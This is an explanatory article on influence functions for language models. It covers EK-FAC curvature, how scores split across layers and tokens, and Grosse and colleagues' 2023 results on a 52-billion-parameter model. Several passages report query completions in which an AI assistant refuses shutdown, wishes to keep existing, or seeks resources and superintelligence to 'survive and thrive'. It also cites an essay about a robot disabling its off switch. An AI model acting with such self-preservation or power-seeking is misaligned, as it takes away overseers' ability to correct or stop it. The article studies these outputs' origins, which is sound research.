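# Localising training-data influence across layers and tokens to guide mechanistic interpretability of language models

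## What does it mean to localise influence in a language model?

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would differ if its training data were slightly different. For a language model, the method gives each training text a score, which is the estimated change in a chosen output, such as the probability of a particular answer, if the training data contained one more copy of that text. Localising influence means splitting this score by which parts of the network would change and which words in the training text would cause the change. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic suggested that splitting the score this way could help to find the neurons and circuits behind a large model's behaviour.

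### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers use collections of neurons to process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Researchers usually count an attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it as one numbered layer.

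Each token position carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasises. A late layer can therefore use what a much earlier layer wrote, which is one reason it is hard to say where in the network anything happens. An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own rule for which earlier positions to copy from and what to copy. An MLP layer multiplies the numbers at a position by one matrix, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function to get the outputs of its neurons, and multiplies those outputs by a second matrix.

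The entries of all these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. They stay fixed once training ends, unlike the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Training sets the parameters by reducing a loss. The loss on a text is the sum, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so it is high when the model gave those tokens low probabilities. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

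### The influence of one text on one answer

Suppose a model gives a surprising answer and a researcher wants to know which training texts made it likely. The researcher could remove a text or add another copy, retrain the model, and compare the two versions, but doing this for every candidate text in a large corpus would take too much computation. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the existing model, without retraining. Frank Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied them to were vision models with 300 million parameters.

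Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, carried the calculation up to language models of 52 billion parameters. They begin with a query, which is a prompt together with the completion whose probability they want to explain. In one of their queries the prompt tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to a shutdown, and the completion is a refusal that professes a wish to go on existing. Write $f$ for the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, and $z$ for a training sequence, meaning a stretch of training text whose influence is in question. In its simplest form the influence of $z$ on the query is

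$$\text{influence}(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The factor on the right, $\nabla L(z)$, is the training gradient, meaning the gradient of the loss on $z$. Its negative is the direction in which an extra copy of $z$ would push the parameters. $H$ is the curvature matrix, here the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply. The query gradient $\nabla f$ gives the rate at which the log-probability of the completion changes with each parameter, so it converts the parameter change into a change in that log-probability.

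The formula follows from how the minimum of the loss moves when one training sequence gets more weight. At the end of ideal training, the parameters are at this minimum, where the gradients of all the training sequences sum to zero. Giving $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$ to that sum, and the parameters move until the total is zero again. Since moving them changes the original sum by $H$ times the displacement, the displacement is $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Its product with $\nabla f$ is the predicted change in the log-probability. Adding one more copy of $z$ to a corpus of $N$ sequences corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, a constant that does not affect how the sequences rank.

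Curvature can strongly affect how influence is divided between layers. Suppose a model has two parameters, each in a different layer. The training sequence pushes both upward with strength 1, and the log-probability of the completion rises at rate 1 with each. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, the first contributes 1/10 = 0.1 to the influence and the second contributes 1/0.1 = 10. Almost all the influence then falls in the second parameter's layer, even though the gradients are identical in both.

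Two assumptions of the derivation do not hold for real language models. Training stops before the minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced $H$ with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and added a constant, called damping, to its diagonal to make the inversion stable. The choice of damping can alter where the influence appears to lie. In the two-parameter example, a damping of 0.9 would cut the larger contribution from 10 to 1 and leave the smaller one almost unchanged. The resulting score estimates how the final model would respond to $z$ while staying close to its present parameters and outputs, rather than the outcome of full retraining.

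The matrix still has as many rows as the model has parameters. Grosse and colleagues inverted it using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers as independent. This assumption makes the score a sum with one term per layer, called the layer share. The training gradient is also a sum over the token positions of the training sequence, which gives a token share for each position. The influence breakdown is a table of these contributions, with layers as rows and training tokens as columns.

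### Components and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model works internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for work on the mechanisms underlying a neural network's generalisation, meaning how it handles whole classes of problems and not just single decisions. Much of this work involves dividing a network into components and finding out what each one does.

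A component is any part of the model that can be studied alone, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. These parts are often poor units of explanation, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions are called SAE features, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular phrase or sentiment. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

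A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information from each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also holds information about "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, matches the current token against this copied information, attends to "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The induction head continues repeated patterns even when the tokens are random, so a memorised table of common word pairs cannot explain its behaviour.

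Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it while the model runs. One such intervention is ablation, which switches the component off, commonly by setting its output to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ablating induction heads in models predicting synthetic token sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference in any of the models.

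Ablation is imprecise because one activation carries many pieces of information at once. Activation patching is more selective: the researcher replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", copies them into the Colosseum run one component at a time, and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so a shift points to the components that handle *which* landmark it is. Copying activity from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and the results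 can differ. Some models also have backup heads that become active when the usual head fails, which makes the usual head look less important than it is.

### Up from components, down from behaviour

Researchers who start from a model's components have tended to study small models first. Elhage and colleagues limited their 2021 study to transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Grosse and colleagues thought that understanding the high-level behaviour of large models this way would probably require reverse engineering a computation with many billions of parameters, which they called "a tall order". The approach has since gone further than that remark suggests. Lindsey and colleagues traced partial circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but they obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they relied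 on a more interpretable substitute model that reproduces the original imperfectly.

Starting from behaviour lets researchers study a refusal to shut down in the model that produces it. But the same words could come from a memorised passage or from something closer to planning, and the output alone doesn't show which. Influential training sequences narrow the possibilities. For the shutdown query, the top sequences for an 810-million-parameter model shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the completion but had little else to do with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues took such results as support for imitation at an abstract level, but conceded that if a planning ability were learned from many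 sequences, possibly no single sequence would rank near the top.

A list of influential training texts does not identify the mechanisms inside the model, but localising their influence can help researchers look for them. Grosse and colleagues write that they start from observable phenomena and work downwards, and hope eventually to "meet in the middle" with mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, presents localising influence to layers and tokens as a way to connect influence functions to mechanistic interpretability, with the eventual goal of "determining which neurons and circuits are responsible for any given pattern of generalization".

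Neither text gives a procedure for getting from a layer to a circuit. The 2023 calculations covered only the MLP parameters and treated the attention parameters as fixed. They therefore could not assign any influence to induction heads, which are attention heads, whatever role those heads played in the answer. Grosse and colleagues added that their approximation cannot model the formation of induction heads, because that requires several parameter matrices to change in coordination.

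It is easier to defend a more modest version of the proposal, in which researchers use influence to decide where to look but not to explain what they find there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that non-mechanistic methods can aid mechanistic analysis. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for attributing behaviour to training data and to model components share core techniques, but that separate communities have mostly developed them in isolation.

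### Three questions about location

The word "localise" covers three questions that need separate answers. Suppose the training data for the earlier example model, which completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", includes an encyclopaedia entry on the Colosseum.

An influence breakdown estimates where in the model one more copy of that entry in the training data would change the weights in a way that affects this completion. The breakdown depends on every factor in the formula. A layer tends to receive a large share when the entry pushes on its parameters, the rest of the data allow those parameters to change, and the change matters to the completion. A layer whose weights would change a lot, but in directions irrelevant to "Rome", receives almost none.

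Patching and ablation test where the model computes "Rome" at run time by changing its activations while holding its weights fixed. Their results may differ from the influence breakdown, because a component can be essential to a computation that further training would hardly alter. For example, a trained model may rely on an induction head whenever a phrase repeats, even though training on one more repetitive text would barely change that head's weights. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) make a similar distinction between what a circuit computes and where in the training corpus it came from, and argue that interpretability research had studied the first but lacked tools for the second.

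An engineer who wants the model to answer "Paris" instead needs to know which layer's weights to edit. ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, rewrites a single fact by changing one MLP matrix, and its inventors chose the layer with the help of a form of activation patching. Their choice presumes that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no relation between the two locations in GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, warn against inferring the location of a behaviour from a successful edit. Most research on editing has dealt with simple facts like the one about the Colosseum, which are the easiest to test. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures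 in Transformers* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether other kinds of learning take place in the same parts of the network.

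## How is one influence score divided among layers and tokens?

Of the three factors in the influence formula, the two gradients are easy to split by layer because every parameter belongs to one layer. The inverse of the curvature matrix is harder to split because it generally mixes parameters from different layers. Grosse and colleagues adopted EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately, to make the inversion computationally feasible. This also allowed them to split the influence score by layer.

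### The gradient of one weight matrix

At token position $t$, each weight matrix $W$ in an MLP layer turns an input vector $a_t$ into an output vector $s_t = W a_t$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives a second vector $d_t$, whose entries are the rates at which the log-probability of the training text changes with each entry of $s_t$.

Now raise the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ slightly. Output $i$ rises in proportion to input $j$, and the log-probability changes in proportion to output $i$. The gradient for that weight at this position is therefore entry $i$ of $d_t$ times entry $j$ of $a_t$. The table of all such products is the outer product $d_t a_t^{\top}$. Since the model applies the same $W$ at every position, the gradient for the whole sequence is a sum:

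$$\nabla_W \log p(z) = \sum_{t} d_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

From here on, "training gradient" means the gradient of this log-probability. The training loss is the negative of the log-probability, so this definition removes the minus sign from the influence formula.

### One block of curvature per layer

For these language models, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix, which researchers can estimate from gradients alone. Grosse and colleagues ran text through the model, sampled a next token at each position from the model's predictions, and backpropagated from the sampled tokens instead of the true ones. The curvature entry for a pair of parameters is the average product of their gradients.

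*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, an approximation of this matrix that takes little compute, to speed up training. The form that Grosse and colleagues used sets to zero every entry that pairs parameters from different weight matrices. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that these entries measure how similarly two sets of parameters move the model's outputs. The result is a block-diagonal matrix, with one square block per weight matrix and zeros elsewhere. Each block is inverted separately, so no layer's parameters affect another layer's term.

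Write $q_\ell$ for the part of the query gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$, $r_{\ell,t}$ for the part of the training gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, $G_\ell$ for the layer's curvature block and $\lambda_\ell$ for its damping. The score becomes

$$\text{influence}(z) \approx \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} q_\ell^{\top} \left(G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I\right)^{-1} r_{\ell,t}$$

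Each term of the double sum is the influence attributed to one layer at one token, so summing over tokens gives a layer's share and summing over layers gives a token's share. The independence assumption applies to weight matrices, so a researcher could also report the two matrices of an MLP layer separately.

Suppose a model has two layers with one parameter each, and the query gradient is (2, 1). The log-probability of the completion then rises at rate 2 with the first layer's parameter and at rate 1 with the second's. The training sequence has two tokens, with training gradients (1, 0) at token 1 and (0.5, 2) at token 2. The curvature is 4 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and there is no damping. Each cell is the layer's query gradient times its training gradient at that token, divided by the layer's curvature. For example, the cell for layer 1 and token 2 is 2 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.25.

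| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Layer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Token share | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

Layer 2 receives most of the influence although the query is only half as sensitive to it, partly because its curvature is lower. If the curvature matrix had an entry linking the two parameters, the total would generally change and the score would no longer be a sum of separate terms for each layer.

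Cells can be negative and cancel positive ones. If the training gradient at token 1 were (1, −2), layer 2 would contribute −2 at token 1 and +2 at token 2. Its layer share would be zero, even though its two cells would be the largest in the table by magnitude. A small layer share can therefore mean either that the layer's contributions are small or that they cancel out, and only the full breakdown by layer and token shows which.

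### Estimating the curvature inside a layer

A single block is still far too large to store. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its curvature block has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC shrinks the problem by assuming that the inputs to a layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The block then factors into two small matrices:

$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[d d^{\top}]$$

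The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The curvature estimate uses $d$ from the tokens sampled from the model. In the example, $A$ has 1 million entries and $S$ has 16 million, and inverting $A$ and $S$ is enough to invert the whole block. Martens and Grosse called the factorisation a major approximation that probably would not become exact under any realistic assumptions, though it seemed fairly accurate in practice.

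The factorisation can get the scale of a layer's curvature wrong, which also distorts the layer shares. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input and output gradient are both 2 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The squared input and squared gradient each average 2, so the K-FAC curvature is 2 × 2 = 4. The true curvature is the average of the squared product, which is 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 8. Because K-FAC halves the curvature, it would double this layer's share without damping.

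*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC, which corrects this error and which Grosse and colleagues used. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. K-FAC in effect expresses the gradient along the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$, divides each coordinate by the matching eigenvalue, which is the product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$, and converts the result back. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along that direction, which would be 8 for the single-weight layer.

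George and colleagues proved that, for the chosen directions, these measured values give the scaling with the smallest sum of squared errors over the curvature block's entries. By that measure, EK-FAC never fits the block worse than K-FAC does. They also warned that a closer fit to the matrix does not guarantee a closer fit to its inverse, which influence functions use. The correction also does not fix the directions if the factorisation gets them wrong. In small eight-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Hong and colleagues found that going from EK-FAC's scaling back to K-FAC's accounted for 41 to 60 per cent of the total approximation error, depending on how long the network had trained.

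The original form of K-FAC relied on the gradient of each matrix being a single outer product, but in a transformer it is a sum over tokens. Researchers who extended K-FAC to convolutional and recurrent networks handled this by adding statistical assumptions, but Grosse and colleagues were not sure that those assumptions hold for transformers. The curvature for $T$ tokens would be $T$ times that of one token if their contributions were independent and $T^2$ times if they were identical, which is a 512-fold difference for the 512-token training sequences they used. The right factor probably varies by direction. They suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be largely independent across tokens, while directions related to a text's topic may stay correlated over long stretches. They therefore estimated $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvature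 along each direction using gradients summed over the whole sequence. This captures correlation between tokens along each direction but can miss correlation between different directions.

For a matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs, storing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues takes about 5.25 times as much memory as storing the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting $A$ and $S$ into two diagonal blocks each, which assumes further independence within a layer. When they tried this on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores correlated slightly less well with those from full EK-FAC.

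### Damping each layer separately

EK-FAC makes damping simple, because adding a constant to the diagonal of the curvature matrix adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set the constant for each layer to 0.1 times that layer's mean eigenvalue. For a direction with a hundred times the mean curvature, this raises the divisor by only 0.1%. For a direction with a thousandth of the mean curvature, the divisor rises from 0.001 to 0.101 times the mean, which cuts the direction's contribution about a hundredfold. Damping limits the influence that can come from directions where the estimated curvature is close to zero.

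Scaling the damping constant to each layer also affects the comparison between layers. In the two-layer example, a common damping of 1 would raise the curvatures to 5 and 2 and change the layer shares to 0.6 and 1, so layer 2 would hold 62.5 per cent of the score instead of 73 per cent. Damping each layer at 0.1 times its own curvature gives shares of about 0.68 and 1.82, which keeps the original proportions. Real layers have millions of eigenvalues each, so even layerwise damping changes the proportions somewhat. It reduces the influence more in layers where much of it lies along directions of low curvature.

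### Making a large scan affordable

The order of multiplication matters a great deal for cost. One can multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature once and reuse the result for every training sequence. Reshape that result for one weight matrix into a matrix $V$ of the same size as $W$. The contribution of token position $t$ through this weight matrix is then

$$d_t^{\top}\, V\, a_t$$

$V$ is a change to the weights that favours the query's completion, adjusted for curvature. $V a_t$ is the change this would cause in the layer's output at position $t$ of the training text, and its product with $d_t$ gives the effect on the text's log-probability. The contribution is large and positive when the weight change would also make the training text more probable through its effect on the layer's output at this position.

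Most of the computation goes into the training gradients. Computing them for the entire pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining the model did, and a researcher who handled one query at a time would have to repeat this for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. The first was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter misses cases where a model generalises between texts that have few words in common. The second was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it.

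That second approach required holding every query's $V$ matrices in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each one to rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 outer products. A matrix of 4,000 by 1,000 then takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Some compressibility is expected because the query gradient for one weight matrix is a sum of one outer product per token, and most queries are short. Multiplying by the inverse curvature removes this guarantee, so they tested the compression on the 52-billion-parameter model and found negligible error in the scores. With hundreds of queries in memory at once, they scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments.

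*LoRIF* (2026) applies low-rank compression to the training gradients instead and stores the factors so that later queries can reuse them. Grosse and colleagues had decided against storing gradients because loading full gradients from disk was slower than recomputing them.

Researchers can use Bergson, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, for EK-FAC and for scoring individual tokens. According to its *Gradient Collection* guide, Bergson keeps a separate gradient for each named parameter matrix by default and can also split gradients by attention head.

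### How to read a token share

A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, the prompt is "The first President of the United States was" and the completion is "George Washington". An influential training sequence contains the phrase "President George Washington". If the phrase matters because the model learns to predict "George" there, the heatmap highlights "President". A reader who assumes the model learned to produce the highlighted word will be off by one token.

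The expression $d_t^{\top} V a_t$ also shows why a token's share is not the influence of the token itself. The input $a_t$ includes information that the attention layers have gathered from earlier tokens, and the gradient $d_t$ reflects every later prediction that the output at position $t$ affects. If some attention heads collected a sentence's content at its full stop, the full stop could receive a large share even though deleting it would change little.

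How much a cell mixes information from different positions depends on its layer. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer, so that layer's output at position $t$ affects only the prediction of the next token. In lower layers, $d_t$ can include gradients from predictions much later in the sequence. Inputs are more mixed in the upper layers, because more attention layers have already brought in information from earlier tokens. Two cells in the same column may therefore reflect quite different parts of the text, even though they share a position.

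The signs of token shares are also hard to interpret. A negative share means that the gradient at that position, taken alone, would push the model away from the completion, but Grosse and colleagues drew little insight from the signs of individual tokens. They recommend using token shares to find which part of a long sequence mattered, roughly at the level of a sentence or paragraph. This is useful because a 512-token training sequence may contain only one relevant phrase.

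### Erasing a token as input or as target

A natural way to think about a token's influence is to ask what would happen without it. The model has to predict each token in a training sequence, and then reads that token as input for predicting later ones. Grosse and colleagues defined a separate influence for each of these two roles.

To erase a token as a prediction target, they drop its term from the training loss but leave the token in the text. The log-probability of a sequence is a sum with one term per predicted token, so a token's output-token influence is the influence of its own term. Like the token shares, the output-token influences add up to the score for the whole sequence, but they group the gradient differently. Suppose the model is learning to predict "hydrogen" after "Water is composed of". The gradient of that prediction flows back through the attention layers and changes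 how the MLP layers process "Water" and "composed" as well as "of". Token shares credit each piece of this gradient to the position where the weights acted, while output-token influence credits all of it to "hydrogen".

Erasing a token as input is harder to define, because removing a word produces a different sentence. Grosse and colleagues found no satisfying definition, so they settled for shrinking the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the bottom of the network, towards zero. The input-token influence is the rate at which the sequence's influence changes with the size of that vector. These values need not add up to the whole score.

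The three measures give different results for the "water" query, whose prompt is "Water is composed of" and whose completion is "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model is a passage about hydrogen cars that contains the same statement. In that passage, the ordinary token shares highlight "of", which looks irrelevant but is the position from which the model predicts "hydrogen". Input-token influence is highest for "water", and output-token influence is highest for "hydrogen". For the shutdown query, the ordinary shares of the passage about the man in the desert highlight words such as "he" and "well", while output-token influence highlights "monster" and "anything to drink". Both examples favour the alternative measures, but they are not a systematic comparison, and Grosse and colleagues kept the simpler shares for most of their heatmaps.

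Computing either alternative naively would take a separate gradient for every token. Grosse and colleagues avoided this with a finite-difference trick, which estimates a rate of change by taking a small step and measuring the difference. Let $p$ be the query gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature. The output-token influence of token $t$ is the product of $p$ with the gradient of that token's log-probability, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes as the parameters move along $p$. So the researchers move the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ along $p$, run the training sequence through the original and the shifted model, and compare:

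$$\text{output influence of token } t \approx \frac{\log p_{\text{shifted}}(t) - \log p_{\text{original}}(t)}{\alpha}$$

One pass through each model gives the log-probabilities of all the tokens at once.

As a check, suppose the training gradients in the two-layer example belong to the predictions of two tokens. Dividing the query gradient (2, 1) by the curvatures 4 and 1 gives $p$ = (0.5, 1). With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the parameters move by (0.005, 0.01). The second token's log-probability, with gradient (0.5, 2), rises by 0.5 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.0225. Dividing this rise by $\alpha$ gives 2.25, the value in the table.

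Input-token influence needs one extra step. Backpropagation gives the rate at which the sequence's log-probability changes with the size of each token's embedding, again for all tokens in one pass. A token's influence is the difference between its rates in the shifted and original models, divided by $\alpha$.

The trick works because influence is symmetric. For small steps, a step towards the query raises the probability of a training token as much as a step towards that token raises the probability of the query. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, built a full attribution method on a similar idea. They trained small GPT-2-style models, took ten steps towards a generated text and ten steps away from it, and ranked training samples by how much their loss differed between the two resulting models.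 To test a ranking, they took one training step on the top samples and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With the top three samples and a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the average change was 101 per cent using both directions, 83 per cent using only steps away from the text, and 22.5 per cent using only steps towards it. However, they tested rankings of whole samples, and ranked by the absolute difference, which discards the sign.

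*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) computes token-level scores without inverting a curvature matrix such as the Hessian. It defines the influence between a training token and a query token using the covariance of their losses as the parameters vary randomly around their trained values. If the two losses tend to fall together, training on one token should help the model predict the other. This method scores every pair of training and query tokens, whereas the breakdown by Grosse and colleagues treats the completion as a whole.

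### When a few tokens hold nearly all the influence

Some of the highest-scoring sequences owed almost their entire score to a handful of tokens, and Grosse and colleagues noticed that these sequences often seemed irrelevant to the query. They therefore adopted a rule for setting them aside. Collect the token shares of a sequence in a list $c$ and compute

$$\frac{\lVert c \rVert_2}{\lVert c \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2}}{\sum_t |c_t|}$$

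If this ratio exceeds 2/3, they mark the sequence as spurious. The ratio is 1 when a single token holds all the influence and about 0.04 when 512 tokens share it equally. Two tokens sharing all the influence equally give 0.71, above the threshold, and three give 0.58, below it, so the rule marks only cases of extreme concentration. It suits long sequences, because it would mark any two-token sequence as spurious, including the one in the worked example.

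The threshold is a rule of thumb, and Grosse and colleagues left open whether the sequences it removes reflect errors in the calculation or real influence. The threshold affects what readers see, because Grosse and colleagues display the highest-scoring sequence that passes for each query unless they state otherwise. A sequence can pass without being relevant. For a query about how to produce a large number of paperclips, the sequence displayed for the 810-million-parameter model is the word "paper" repeated, which passes because its influence is spread over enough tokens.

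## Which layers carried the influence in a 52-billion-parameter model?

On average, influence was spread nearly evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues grouped the layers into nine blocks and averaged each block's share of the influence over 25,000 pairs, made up of 50 randomly selected queries and the 500 most influential training sequences for each. Individual queries differed considerably from this average. Some had most of their influence in the upper layers and others in the middle, apparently depending on what kind of text the model was completing.

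### Profiles for different kinds of query

The model was the largest of four, and Anthropic lists the others at 810 million, 6.4 billion and 22 billion parameters. All the influence calculations used pretrained models, but some of the completions, such as the refusal to shut down, came from a fine-tuned AI assistant. For those completions, the scores estimate how training texts affect the pretrained model's probability of the same words, and exclude any effect of fine-tuning. The shares cover only the MLP weights, so "upper layers" here means the MLPs in those layers.

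Influence was mostly in the upper layers for memorised quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* (prompted with "Happy families are all alike"), and for simple facts, such as the composition of water. It was mostly in the middle layers for a word problem about selling clips, a binary search program with meaningless variable names, and a translation from English to Mandarin. The same was true for queries in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, though some of the influence was in the bottom and top layers. Grosse and colleagues saw roughly the same patterns in the 810-million-parameter model, but less consistently.

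If the upper layers mainly choose the exact words, we would expect the influence for quotations to lean towards them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) presents evidence that layers divide the work in this way when a model runs. Skipping a layer in the first half of a network changed what later layers computed, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. The second half mostly made small adjustments to next-token probabilities. A training text that contains the completion word for word could therefore raise the completion's probability through the upper layers alone, while a text that shares only a method of solution would have to act through earlier layers.

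The upper layers may instead dominate because the influential texts repeat the completion, whatever the kind of task. For famous quotations, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical passages, and for simple facts they often stated the answer outright. The kinds of query also differ in the length of their completions. The completion about water is three words long, while the solution to the clips problem is a whole paragraph. Grosse and colleagues published detailed profiles for 16 queries that they chose themselves, with 50 sequences each, so there are only a handful of examples of each kind of query. Comparing texts that repeat a completion with texts that paraphrase it, for the same query, would help to separate these explanations.

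Even for a single query, the layers that carried the influence varied widely from sequence to sequence. Grosse and colleagues found this for three queries, including the one about paperclips, when they sorted the top 500 sequences by centre of mass, the average layer depth weighted by influence. Many earlier studies had computed influence only for the final layer to save time, and Grosse and colleagues concluded that this shortcut would miss important patterns. Depth also matters when researchers use influence to filter out mislabelled training examples. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) mostly got the best results on this task from early and middle attention layers.

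### Scoring with one third of the layers

Grosse and colleagues ranked the training sequences again, separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the layers, to see which texts influenced the model through each part of the network. Each ranking sums only the terms from its own third.

In the "superintelligent" query, an AI assistant, asked about its goals, says it wants to become super intelligent and gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". For the upper third of the layers, the most influential sequence was a management text about organisations that innovate fast enough to "survive and thrive". For the middle third, it was an essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch. Grosse and colleagues also show this essay as an influential sequence when all layers are counted. For the lower third, the top sequence was an article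 that mentions "fake superintelligent video".

They describe the middle-layer texts as generally more related in theme, and the lower- and upper-layer texts as overlapping with the completion in wording. The lower-layer article fits this description poorly because, besides sharing a word with the completion, it imagines an AI that turns on the rulers who trained it, which is close to the query's theme.

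The contrast is cleaner for the "inflation" query, whose prompt is "Inflation is often measured using" and whose completion is "the Consumer Price Index". The most influential text for the upper third of the layers explains retail inflation in India and names the index several times. The top text for the lower third reports on the American index for July 2018. The top text for the middle third discusses the trade deficit, consumer confidence and house prices but never mentions the index. Because the query involves a simple fact, most of its influence was in the upper layers. The middle layers contributed less, and the text ranked first there was on the right subject but did not contain the answer. A text can therefore rank first in the middle layers without giving the model any direct way to learn the completion.

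These rankings were drawn only from the 10,000 sequences with the highest total scores, about the top 0.1 per cent, since most scans covered at least 10 million sequences. A text whose positive contribution in the middle layers was cancelled by a negative one in the upper layers would be excluded, even if it had the largest effect of any text on the middle layers. Searching the whole corpus by middle-layer share might therefore turn up quite different texts. The published evidence is also thin, with only one top sequence per third of the layers for each of two queries, and readers must judge these sequences for themselves.

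Grosse and colleagues saw these results as consistent with Kevin Meng's work on ROME, which located factual knowledge in the middle layers. But ROME edits simple facts, and Grosse and colleagues found that the influence for simple factual queries was concentrated in the upper layers.

### Trying the method on open models

All of these profiles come from Anthropic's private models, so outside researchers cannot recompute them. Others have since run EK-FAC on open models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* applied it to Pythia-2.8B with a query, taken from the 2023 study, in which a person asks an assistant about its objective function. Both EK-FAC and the paper's own method gave poor results. The paper suggests that the model was too small, that 400 candidate training texts were too few, and that adding up the scores over the whole completion may also have hurt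 the results. The first reason fits the superficial word matches that Grosse and colleagues found with their smallest model.

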